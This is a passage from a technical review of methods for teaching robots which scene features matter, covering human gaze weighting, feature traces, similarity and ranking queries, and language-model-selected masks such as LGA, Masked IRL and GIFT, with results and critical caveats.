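All of these gains depend on giving gaze very little weight. In GazeAct's six-task comparison, a weight of $\lambda = 0.001$ gave the 73.5% success rate. Raising it to 0.01 gave 58.0%, slightly worse than using no gaze, and raising it to 10 gave 38.0%. Pani and Yang found the same pattern in simulation, where success was 90.8% at 0.001, 82.2% at 0.01 and 41.6% at 10, compared with 82.0% without gaze.

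Both papers conclude that gaze works best when it influences training only weakly. That makes sense if the heat maps are partly wrong, because a small $\lambda$ gives the demonstrated actions more influence where the two conflict. Researchers also have to find the right weight for each system. GABRIL used $\lambda = 10$ for Atari and 0.0001 for CARLA, although these values are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the losses. Testing several weights on a physical robot takes hundreds of trials. If researchers choose the best weight using the same trials in which they measure the gain from gaze, they will overestimate that gain.

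### The demonstration device changes where people look

People look at different things when they operate a robot than when they use their hands. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had 16 people move cutlery to a cup or a knife rest. Eight of them used their bare hands, a handheld gripper, a robot arm that they guided directly, and a teleoperated arm that copied a second arm they held. The other eight used their hands, either with normal vision or while seeing the scene through a headset, which showed it from their own viewpoint or from above.

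The researchers measured how often gaze was closer to the object or its destination than to the hand or gripper. People watched the gripper significantly more when teleoperating the arm than they watched their own hand when working bare-handed, probably because they couldn't feel what the gripper was doing and had to monitor it by eye. Monitoring the gripper is part of the person's task, but recording it is of little use to the robot, which already gets its gripper's position from its joint sensors.

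Ishida and colleagues then tested what this does to a policy. They trained a gaze predictor on the recordings from each device and applied all the predictors to the same teleoperated demonstrations. In the training images, they kept the area around the predicted gaze point clear and blended the rest with a fractal pattern. Each policy had to pick up a fork and place it in a cup, with 16 trials for each step and condition:

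| Source of gaze data | Pick | Place | Pick, with distractors | Place, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Bare hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Handheld gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Arm guided directly | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Teleoperated arm | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Adding gaze from the teleoperated arm made the policy much worse. It never picked up the fork, while the policy without gaze succeeded 7 times out of 16. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even with so few trials.

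The best evidence in these studies that gaze can narrow the generalisation gap comes from gaze recorded while the demonstrator worked with bare hands. Averaged over picking and placing, the gap between scenes with and without distractors fell from 40.6 to 12.5 points. This 28-point reduction comes from a single task, and its 95% interval, about 1 to 55 points, only just excludes zero. The fractal pattern alone can't explain the improvement, because the policies trained with gaze recorded during teleoperation had the same pattern in their images and failed.

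GazeAct's operators also used a teleoperated arm, yet their gaze helped, perhaps because the two methods use gaze differently. GazeAct leaves the images intact and adds a weak loss, so a policy can recover from a misleading heat map. Ishida and colleagues obscured most of the image, so if the clear area was around the gripper, the fork was barely visible. They also relied on predicted gaze, and their predictor may have struggled when gaze moved between several objects.

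These results suggest recording gaze while people do the task by hand and collecting the robot demonstrations separately. Another option is to tell people where to look. When Ishida and colleagues asked participants to look at the object while picking it up and at the destination while placing it, they did so more often. But gaze that follows instructions shows what the experimenter considers important, so it is no longer independent evidence of what the person was using.

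### What gaze cannot show

Even accurate gaze data shows only where someone looked. A person who looks at a cup before grasping it may be checking its position, tilt, fullness or cleanliness. Ishida and colleagues point out that a fixation gives the place and time of a relevant cue but does not directly show what information the person took from it. Markers and speech are more specific. With gaze, the policy has to infer the relevant property from the demonstrated actions, which are the original source of the ambiguity. If the cup in the demonstrations was always red and always on the left, the robot can't determine from the person's gaze whether to go to the red object or to the cup.

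People also act on things they are no longer looking at. Someone who checked where the coffee machine was before picking up the cup may carry it most of the way there without looking at the machine again. GABRIL's heat maps include neighbouring frames for this reason, but they can't cover something the person saw a minute earlier or has known for years.

Gaze recordings also miss what the demonstrator sees only in peripheral vision. A person can steer a cup around a laptop without looking directly at it, and the heat map then leaves out the laptop even though it changed the path of the arm. Gong and colleagues mention the difficulty of modelling peripheral vision as one reason for replacing gaze with maps from a model. Leaving an object out of the heat map does less harm than forgetting to mention it when teaching with CIVIL, because a gaze loss with a small weight doesn't delete anything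 from the image. The policy can still learn to avoid the laptop if the demonstrations make this clear enough.

The opposite error occurs when people look at things that don't affect what they do. A sudden movement or a bright object can attract their gaze, and someone who always leaves a bowl beside the cup may glance at the bowl out of habit. The loss then trains the policy to attend to the spurious cue. Recording gaze is useful because people don't have to know or describe their own reasons, but a fixation on an object doesn't prove that the object affected their actions.

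A robot can also learn where to look without any human gaze data. In *EyeRobot 2.0*, Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot to direct two simulated eyes within the images from a fixed stereo camera. The robot earned more reward for looking at objects that helped it predict the demonstrator's actions. In the coffee demonstrations, the bowl would predict the actions as well as the cup, so this reward could not distinguish them. But the list of objects to choose from would exclude the bowl, because Hari and colleagues restricted it to things the robot handles in the task.

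## Teaching features through examples and comparisons

Unlike a gaze recording, examples and comparisons can directly teach a robot which features of a scene matter to a person, before the robot learns the task itself. Bobu and Peng recommend teaching features first because demonstrations show how to do a task but only indirectly show what matters in it. Once a robot can measure its distance from a laptop, for example, it can use that feature in other tasks and for people who care about it to different degrees.

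### Moving the robot along one feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) asked people for movements, called feature traces, instead of numerical labels. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, a person puts the gripper above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The person only has to make sure that the feature keeps decreasing along the way.

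Their method, FERL, trains a network $\phi$ that takes the state of the scene $s$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. It compares states in pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy choices:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\,y \ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)\,\big].$$

If $s$ comes before $s'$ in the same trace, $y$ is 1. If $s$ and $s'$ are the starting states of two different traces, or their end states, $y$ is 0.5. This pulls the values of the two states together and puts all the traces on one scale. A trace contained 39 states on average, which makes 741 pairs, so ten traces give 7,410 pairs plus 90 pairs of starting or end states. Many of these pairs are nearly redundant because neighbouring states are so similar.

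An expert taught six features on a real arm, including height above the table, keeping a cup upright and closeness to a person. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces per feature, the only one they identified as a poor match was the feature that penalised passing between two objects.

Spurious cues can also affect the features themselves. If the laptop never moves during the traces, closeness to the laptop is the same as closeness to one spot on the table, so the expert had to move it between traces for a test with the laptop in a new place. The researchers usually gave the network 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects. When they added nine for the gripper's orientation, the network picked up spurious correlations, and the features for closeness to the moved laptop and closeness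 to a person became significantly worse. An automatic rule for choosing between positions and orientation was right about 85% of the time.

The team also compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learned a reward from up to ten full demonstrations. FERL learned one missing feature from traces and its weight from a correction. FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states. However, the true reward was a weighted sum of features, which is the form FERL assumes.

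Twelve people, all with a technical background, then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features also beat the baseline, although an expert still supplied the corrections that set the weights. A longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extended traces to learning from demonstrations. The person teaches the features one at a time and then demonstrates how to combine them.

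### Choosing the two most similar motions

People can't always break their reasons down into single features to trace. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead showed people three robot motions and asked which two were most alike. Motions that look different can still be alike in everything the person cares about.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the embedding of a motion $\xi$, and let $d$ be the squared distance between two embeddings. If the person says that $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are alike and $\xi_3$ is the odd one out, the loss is

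$$\max\big(d(\xi_1,\xi_2) - d(\xi_1,\xi_3) + \alpha,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(\xi_1,\xi_2) - d(\xi_2,\xi_3) + \alpha,\,0\big).$$

It is zero once the two similar motions are closer to each other than either is to the third, by at least a margin $\alpha$.

Here is a small example. In motions A and B, the robot carries a cup around a laptop, and in C it carries the cup over the laptop. A bowl is on the left in A and C and on the right in B. The person says that A and B are alike. Suppose the embedding has two entries. The first is $p$ if the cup goes around the laptop and 0 otherwise, and the second is $q$ if the bowl is on the right and 0 otherwise. With $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the robot places A closer to C than to B, because the bowl counts for more than the laptop. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies $p$ by 1.2 and $q$ by 0.8 at each step:

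| Steps | Laptop weight $p$ | Bowl weight $q$ | $d(A,B)$ | $d(A,C)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.07 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 2.99 | 0 |

Training on this answer then stops, leaving the bowl's weight at half its original value. To reduce it further, the robot needs queries that make the person weigh a large change in the bowl against a small change near the laptop. If the bowl had always been on the left when the cup went around the laptop and on the right when it didn't, no answer could have shown whether the person cared about the bowl's position or the cup's path.

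In simulation, SIRL learned from between 100 and 1,000 answers from a simulated person who compared motions on four known features. The researchers tested whether a linear function could recover those features from the embedding, which is close to the recovery error in the formal definition of alignment. They also used the embedding to learn 20 new preferences. The baselines were an unsupervised network, networks trained on preferences instead of similarities, and an untrained random network. With 1,000 answers, SIRL beat all the baselines, both in a small grid world and on a simulated arm whose motions each consisted of 2,037 numbers. With only 100 answers on the arm, it predicted preferences no better than the random network. The random network often beat the networks trained on preferences, probably because they had learned features that merely correlated with their training data.

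Ten people then answered 100 similarity queries each, and the researchers pooled the answers. The resulting embedding was twice as predictive of the true features as a random one. It also predicted people's preferences better, though the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. An embedding trained on nine people's answers worked almost as well for the tenth, so new users may not have to answer similarity queries themselves. But the human study compared the embedding only with a random network, which is an easy baseline. Some participants misjudged motions because they saw them on a flat screen, and some didn't know how to weigh one feature against the other. The researchers had also described the two features beforehand, and acknowledge that this almost "engineered" what people paid attention to.

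### Ranking videos

FERL and SIRL both worked with lists of positions and angles. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, applied similar ideas to camera images with a method called RAPL. The person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. RAPL treats the best video $i$ as a reference point and trains the encoder to place the second-best video $j$ closer to it than the worst video $k$, by maximising

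$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}.$$

The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video with those of another so that the total difference between the matched frames' embeddings is as small as possible. The order of the frames doesn't affect $d$, so a video and its reverse count as equivalent.

A video can rank below another and still resemble the best one more closely, for instance if the robot's motion is nearly perfect until it drops the cup. RAPL's loss assumes that the higher-ranked video is always more similar to the best one.

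After this training, the robot earns more reward the more closely its camera frames match those of a preferred demonstration. In the main simulated task, an arm had to push two objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL led to success in about 70% of trials, similar to training with the true reward. None of the six other learned rewards led to success in much more than 10%. Five of them used the same frame matching with other representations, which suggests that RAPL's advantage came from its representation. The sixth, a network that predicted the reward directly from images, learned from the same 150 rankings but didn't use the ten expert demonstrations that RAPL matched frames against, so that comparison was less even.

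RAPL's success rate fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. When the researchers added objects in irrelevant colours and asked the robot to group only the rectangular ones, RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time. They also learned the representation from videos of one robot arm, a Franka, and used it to train another, a Kuka. The success rate was again comparable to that of training with the true reward, while the other learned rewards barely worked.

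In all these tests, the policy received the true positions of the objects, and only the reward depended on images. The results therefore show that the reward worked with irrelevant colours and a new robot, but not that a camera-based policy would. The video rankings also came from a simulated person.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, followed this up with real people's rankings and a physical arm. The robot had to pick up a cup by the handle, place a fork gently in a bowl, and hold a bag of chips by its edge. For each task, RAPL learned from 20 human rankings and then generated 200 rankings of its own, which the researchers used to fine-tune a camera-based policy. The end user judged the result in 15 random arrangements:

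| Share of motions the user approved | Cup | Fork | Chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Reward predicted directly, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Reward predicted directly, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| No learned reward, 100 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

With 45 trials per method, RAPL's advantage over direct prediction from the same 20 rankings is too large to be chance if the trials were independent. Its 17-point advantage over direct prediction from 60 rankings could be chance, since the standard error is about 10 points. The test arrangements were also of the same kind as those in the videos the robot had made for ranking, so the test shows that the robot learned how people wanted the task done, but doesn't measure how well it handles unseen variations.

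### Learning from what people try out

Users might teach a robot features without answering any questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) had 25 people customise the signals of a small wheeled robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. People tried promising options on the robot and ignored the rest. The method, CLEA, uses the same kind of loss as SIRL. It draws two behaviours from the group a person tried and one from the group they ignored, or the other way round, and treats the two from the same group as alike. This signal is noisy because someone may ignore a good option simply by not scrolling far enough.

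The researchers then asked 42 new people to rank signals and measured how well each embedding predicted their choices. The best embeddings for videos and sounds combined CLEA with an unsupervised loss. For head movements, an untrained random network did as well as CLEA.

In another test, which used a linear model of each person's preferences, a version of CLEA came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but three of the seven methods were versions of CLEA. The version without an unsupervised loss came first only once, so browsing data seems most useful as a supplement to unsupervised training. CLEA may work less well with people who already know the robot, because they have less reason to explore.

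### Features that matter only sometimes

A feature's importance can depend on the circumstances. Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold. With the methods above, the robot would have to relearn this dependence as part of the reward for each new preference. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, build it into the feature itself. Their calibrated feature takes the ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, and the whole state of the scene, and returns an adjusted value. If the stove is cold, every distance should get the same value.

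To teach a feature that depends on context, a person compares two scenes and says in which one the robot respects the feature better, or that there is no difference. The loss is essentially FERL's, with $y = 0.5$ for "no difference". In simulation, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to learn an equally accurate reward. With 5 to 10 queries, its reward was up to 15% more accurate than theirs. Before these queries, the baselines had received as many answers as the method, but as preferences over many tasks. In the first experiment, the researchers assumed that the person knew which feature depended on context, so all 100 of the method's answers went to that feature. The advantage shrank when all three features depended on context.

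When stove heat varied continuously, the method didn't fully learn its motivating example, that distance from a cold stove is irrelevant, because too few of the randomly chosen queries covered that case. Twelve people later taught it their preferences for carrying sharp utensils, with heat and sharpness limited to a few fixed levels. They rated the calibrated features significantly higher than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off after 50 answers per feature.

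Participants also disagreed about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six of the twelve shared a general view, while the other six had five variants among them. This limits how far researchers can rely on pooling people's answers, the approach they used for SIRL. Pooling can teach a robot that sharpness matters, but a person may still have to teach it how much.

### Effort, information and simulated people

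A feature trace provides hundreds of ordered pairs, but someone has to move the robot's arm, which is impractical with a large robot. Bobu and colleagues also note that people may not know how to trace an abstract feature such as comfort. When a trace doesn't run from the feature's highest value to its lowest, the person may have to rate its start and end from 0 to 10, and traces were meant to avoid such numerical labels.

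Comparisons are easier to make, but each one carries little information. Choosing between two options gives at most 1 bit, picking the two most similar of three at most 1.6, and ranking three videos at most 2.6. They can also be slow. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task on the physical robot took about a day, or roughly two and a half minutes per ranking if a day means eight hours. In Dennler and colleagues' study, choosing a favourite from three signals took 27 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for trying out a signal while browsing.

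Much of the evidence comes from simulated people, especially for SIRL, RAPL and calibrated features:

| Method | Training input from simulated people | Training input from real people |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | None | 10 traces per feature from each of 12 users, plus an expert's |
| SIRL | 100 to 1,000 answers | 1,000 answers from 10 users |
| RAPL | 25 to 150 rankings | 20 rankings per task |
| CLEA | None | About 1,800 choices from 25 users |
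| Calibrated features | 100 answers per feature | 100 answers per feature from each of 12 users |

A simulated person answers using features the researchers wrote down, so there is always a correct representation for the robot to find. Real people may use features nobody has listed, or change their minds. SIRL's improvement was much smaller with real people, which suggests simulations overstate the benefit.

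Even the studies with real people rarely tested whether a robot can discover someone's own reasons. The participants who taught FERL and SIRL already knew which features to teach. The participants who taught CLEA and calibrated features expressed their own preferences, but the researchers measured predicted choices and ratings, not whether a robot completed a task in unseen scenes.

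## Letting a language model pick the relevant features

Much of what a person could teach a robot about a task is common knowledge. Almost anyone asked to fetch some fruit would look for the apple and ignore the drill beside it. Language models such as GPT-4 have learned much of this knowledge from text, so researchers have tried using them in place of a person to select the features the robot should keep. The person still gives the instruction, and the language model selects the features before the robot learns the task.

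### Language-guided abstraction

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, introduced a method called LGA, which has three steps:

1. Software turns the camera image into a text list of the objects in it, with their colours and positions.
2. GPT-4 answers yes-or-no questions about whether each type of object and each colour fits the instruction.
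3. Software turns the answers back into an image in which the relevant objects are white and everything else is black.

A policy then learns from these masked images by behaviour cloning, without receiving the instruction. If the instruction is "bring me the heart", a red heart and a pink one look identical in the masked image, so the policy can't learn to depend on the colour.

Peng and colleagues tested 13 instructions in a simulator with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. Eighteen people wrote lists of relevant features by hand and edited lists written by GPT-4. Policies based on GPT-4's lists did about as well as those based on people's lists, and both needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary cloning. Editing GPT-4's lists took people significantly less time than writing their own. Some of that saving came from the awkward format, which made people enter every colour and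 texture for "bring me the heart" instead of just "any colour".

Three of the researchers decided what counted as a correct list, and they made at least one mistake. Their list for "a consonant with a warm colour" left out the letter T, which GPT-4 included. GPT-4 made mistakes too, such as counting plain yellow as multicoloured. Each list also determined which objects appeared in the training demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

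To study spurious cues, the team then trained policies on 50 demonstrations in which the target had only some of the possible colours, and tested them with new colours or an extra object. LGA did better than cloning from full images, even though the cloned policy had extra demonstrations with added noise to make it more robust. To test ambiguous instructions, they trained policies on scenes with either a tomato or an apple, then showed both at once and asked for "a tomato", "an apple" or "a fruit", which was a new instruction. LGA again did better. But LGA's masks used exact object outlines from the simulator, while the cloned policy had to find the objects in raw images, so the outlines may explain part of the advantage.

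### Preferences the instruction leaves out

LGA keeps only what the instruction implies. If someone says "throw away the can" and then walks around a drill on the floor, LGA masks out the drill. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extended LGA to infer such unspoken preferences from behaviour. The method, PLGA, looks for two demonstrations in which the person moved differently even though LGA produced the same mask for both. GPT-4 then receives lists of the two scenes' similarities and differences, and returns possible reasons for the change in behaviour, with confidence scores $p_i$ that add up to 1.

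The robot decides whether to ask the person by calculating the entropy of these scores:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64. That is below the threshold of 1, so the robot adopts the most likely reason. Four reasons with scores of 0.25 each give 1.39, so the robot asks the person to describe the preference in words. GPT-4 then selects the features again, taking the preference into account.

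In simulation, the researchers tested nine preferences that most people share, such as avoiding a hot stove. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary cloning, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of the nine. They tested policies on five scenes per task, so one extra success raised a policy's score by 20 percentage points. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, PLGA learned to avoid a laptop after a person demonstrated avoiding a drill.

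Twelve people then took part in a study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food. Policies trained after asking participants about their preferences did significantly better than those trained with LGA, which skips that step. Participants also found it easier to describe a preference than to edit a list of features. The researchers judged the policies against feature lists that the participants had specified, which makes this the most direct comparison with individuals' choices in this line of work. However, participants produced those lists by editing GPT-4's suggestions, which may have made the lists more like the model's.

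The entropy rule also fails when GPT-4 assigns a high score to a common reason but the person's real reason is unusual, because the robot doesn't ask.

### Masking a reward instead of an image

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies the idea to reward learning. A robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each moment: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each number as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$).

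During training, the algorithm adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\ell$ is the instruction, $s$ is a state from a demonstration, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with noise added to its $j$th number. The total loss is the usual reward-learning loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$. The noise creates states that nobody demonstrated, in which an irrelevant object has moved and nothing else has. This breaks the correlation, as an extra demonstration with the bowl out of place would.

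Suppose the person says "stay away from the laptop" but always sits right beside it during the demonstrations. The robot can carry the mug across the table at the 20 cm mark or the 90 cm mark. Its reward is a weighted sum of its distances from the laptop and from the person, with weights that add up to 1. The laptop stays at 40 cm, and in the changed scene the person moves to 100 cm:

| Scene | Route | Distance to laptop | Distance to person | Reward with equal weights | Reward with laptop only |
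|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 | 20 |
| Training | 90 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm | 50 | 50 |
| Person moved | 20 cm | 20 cm | 80 cm | 50 | 20 |
| Person moved | 90 cm | 50 cm | 10 cm | 30 | 50 |

Both rewards favour the 90 cm route in training, so the demonstrations can't be used to tell the two rewards apart. The mask requires the reward to stay the same when the person moves, so the person's weight must be zero. In the changed scene, the masked reward still favours the 90 cm route, while the reward with equal weights favours a route that takes the mug within 20 cm of the laptop.

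With the masked reward, the robot follows the instruction, but it also carries hot coffee within 10 cm of the person. If the person would mind that, the instruction was incomplete and the mask removed an important feature.

### How well Masked IRL works

The researchers simulated people who wanted to be near, wanted to avoid, or didn't care about each of five features, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences, excluding indifference to all five. They trained on 40 of these and then briefly fine-tuned on 30 new ones. They mainly compared Masked IRL with a reward network that received the instruction but no mask. Masked IRL's win rate, which is how often the learned reward correctly identifies the better of two motions, was up to 15% higher, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

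People often give vaguer instructions, such as "stay away" or just "table". In that case, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a complete instruction. The right one was among its proposals 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues also checked the resulting masks against the true preferences:

| Instruction | Share of kept numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were kept |
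|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

Clarifying the instructions helped the masks remove a lot of irrelevant content but didn't help them keep what was relevant. Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the unmasked network with vague instructions. That figure combines the benefits of masking and clarification. It is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a user couldn't identify without already knowing the right answers.

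Finally, two experts guided a real arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded motions and measured how far the choice fell short of the best one available. GPT-4o's masks reduced this shortfall by 44.8% relative to the unmasked network, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%. Mistakes in the masks therefore removed about a quarter of the possible benefit. The test measured the quality of the reward, not whether the robot completed the handover in new scenes.

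### Extending an intent to new objects

A mask can show that the laptop matters, but not what to do about a tablet. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, address this by inferring a broader intent from the demonstrations. Suppose a person packs a paintbrush into a bag for an art class. GPT-4o compares the demonstrations with default motions and summarises the difference, for example as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, it matches each one to an object from training or labels it a distractor. Modelling clay becomes "paintbrush", and a toothbrush becomes "distractor". The robot then applies the reward it has already learned to this translated scene:

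$$\tilde{R}(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big),$$

where $\xi'$ is a motion in the new scene, $\hat\omega$ is the inferred intent and $f_{\hat\omega}$ is the translation. Nothing needs retraining.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a simulated arm with more than 50 objects. The tasks were placing a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They compared it with three other ways of matching objects:

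- **Appearance:** this treats a broomstick as similar to a paintbrush.
- **Wording:** this treats a toothbrush as similar to a paintbrush.
- **GPT-4o without an intent:** the model matches the objects by common sense alone.

GIFT's win rate was 7% higher than the next best method's on the mug and spill tasks, and 20% higher on the backpack and drawer tasks, where the same objects could serve different intents.

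The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most informative because it shows what the demonstrations add to the model's general knowledge. Without an inferred intent, the model often misclassified relevant objects as distractors. However, its prompt still contained instructions to use the intent, preceded by a note to ignore them, which may have hurt its performance.

The researchers used each method to score four possible motions of a real robot arm, each with a different new object. GIFT gave higher scores to packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as intended. This again tests how the reward ranks motions rather than whether the robot succeeds at the task.

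They also prove that the translation causes little error if the reward barely changes between objects that are similar under the intent. But that similarity is a yes-or-no judgement by GPT-4o, so the proof doesn't guarantee a small error when GPT-4o confidently matches the wrong objects.

### Common reasons and personal ones

A language model provides reasons that people commonly have, which may not be the reasons of the person giving the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues, for example, explicitly ask GPT-5.2 which features "a typical human would consider necessary". The PLGA paper notes that text from the internet is biased and doesn't represent people's preferences worldwide.

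Common sense is enough for the cup and the bowl, because hardly anyone considers the bowl when reaching for the cup. But someone might keep the cup away from the bowl because the bowl belonged to their grandmother, and the language model would likely remove the bowl as irrelevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) acknowledges that such common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

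PLGA, Masked IRL and GIFT use demonstrations to narrow down the possible intents, but several intents often fit the same demonstrations. A paintbrush and a sketchbook could be art supplies, a birthday present or things to return to a friend, and the language model will probably pick the most common explanation.

General knowledge alone also doesn't reliably identify the relevant features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to list features from a task description, without having it compare demonstrations. It tended to include many irrelevant ones. On a simulated arm with objects in new places, rewards that used these features averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (the worst motion) to 1 (the best), compared with 0.37 for random motions and 0.36 for rewards learned directly from the raw state.

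The studies rarely test whether a model's choices match a particular person's reasons:

| Method | Who defined the right answer | What real people did |
|---|---|---|
| LGA | Three researchers | 18 people wrote and edited lists of features |
| PLGA | Researchers in simulation, participants in the user study | 12 people described preferences and edited lists |
| Masked IRL | Researchers, as preset preferences | Two experts demonstrated those preferences |
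| GIFT | Researchers, as preset intents | Demonstrations on the real arm |

In Masked IRL's main simulation, the instructions already covered the features behind each preference. GPT-4o kept every relevant number, which shows that it can translate a complete instruction into a mask, but the simulation didn't test whether it can guess what someone left unsaid.

### When the model drops a needed feature

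The robot can't recover a feature that LGA drops, just as it can't recover one that CIVIL masks. A variant that also received the original image was still more robust than ordinary cloning, so keeping the image is a sensible precaution, although it lets the spurious cues back in.

Hwang and colleagues compared their penalty with a stricter version that set irrelevant numbers to zero. With perfect masks, both beat the unmasked network. With GPT-4o's masks, the strict version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because it couldn't use the demonstrations to correct errors in the mask. The penalty lets the reward depend on a masked number if the demonstrations clearly require it.

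This protection fails when the demonstrations are ambiguous, which is when the mask is most needed. If GPT-4o had kept the person and dropped the laptop in the example above, the penalty would have forced the laptop's weight to zero instead. The resulting weights would have fit the training scenes just as well, but once the person moved, the robot would have carried the coffee past the laptop at a distance of 20 cm.

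### Scenes already described in words

All four methods need a description of the scene first. In simulation, LGA and PLGA received exact outlines and names for every object. On the real robot, they relied on image-recognition software, and most failures occurred when the software detected an object but described it badly. Masked IRL needs the positions of the relevant objects as separate, labelled numbers, and GIFT assumes that each object already has a name.

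Other systems work more directly with camera images. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) uses the instruction to find distracting objects and paints them out before a VLA receives the image. When the target was among similar kinds of objects, the success rate rose from 43.0% to as much as 77.5%. *PEEK* (2025) uses a vision-language model to mark where the policy should attend, and warns that the policy inherits that model's biases and errors.

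A language model can select only from the features in the description it receives. If the description mentions a coffee machine but not the light on it, the model cannot select the light.

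## Correcting a feature list after the robot errs

A feature list can seem complete until the robot does something the person didn't want. The person can then say what went wrong, push the robot's arm or demonstrate the task again. The hard part is working out which fault in the list caused the error.

### Three faults in a feature list

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a table and plans its path from a weighted list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, which presents a repair method called FLEX, distinguishes three faults:

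- A feature is missing. The list doesn't include the distance to the laptop, so the robot carries the coffee over it.
- A feature is irrelevant. The list includes the distance to a bowl that the person doesn't care about.
- A feature has the wrong level of generality. The list includes the distance to the laptop, but the person meant all electronics.

More demonstrations can make up for an irrelevant feature. Once the person has shown the task with the bowl in enough different places, the learning algorithm can reduce the weight on the bowl feature to zero. The other two faults require a change to the list, because no weight on the distance to the laptop will make the robot avoid a phone at the other end of the table.

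### ALGAE: adding one feature at a time

ALGAE, the 2024 method from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, only adds missing features. It starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats three steps:

1. An algorithm learns the feature weights from the person's demonstrations.
2. The robot computes the best path under those weights.
3. GPT-4o compares this path with a demonstration, names one feature that explains the difference, and writes code to calculate it.

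The loop ends when the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration. Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying a mug, with four preferences such as keeping away from a laptop. With objects in new places, ALGAE averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 (the worst motion) to 1 (the best). GPT-4o averaged 0.57 when it proposed features and weights without comparing any paths. ALGAE's advantage varied widely by preference. It scored 0.93 against GPT-4o's 0.61 for keeping away from the laptop, but both methods scored 0.53 for keeping away from a person. On a real four-legged robot in a cluttered room, ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation because GPT-4o on its own included features for irrelevant objects.

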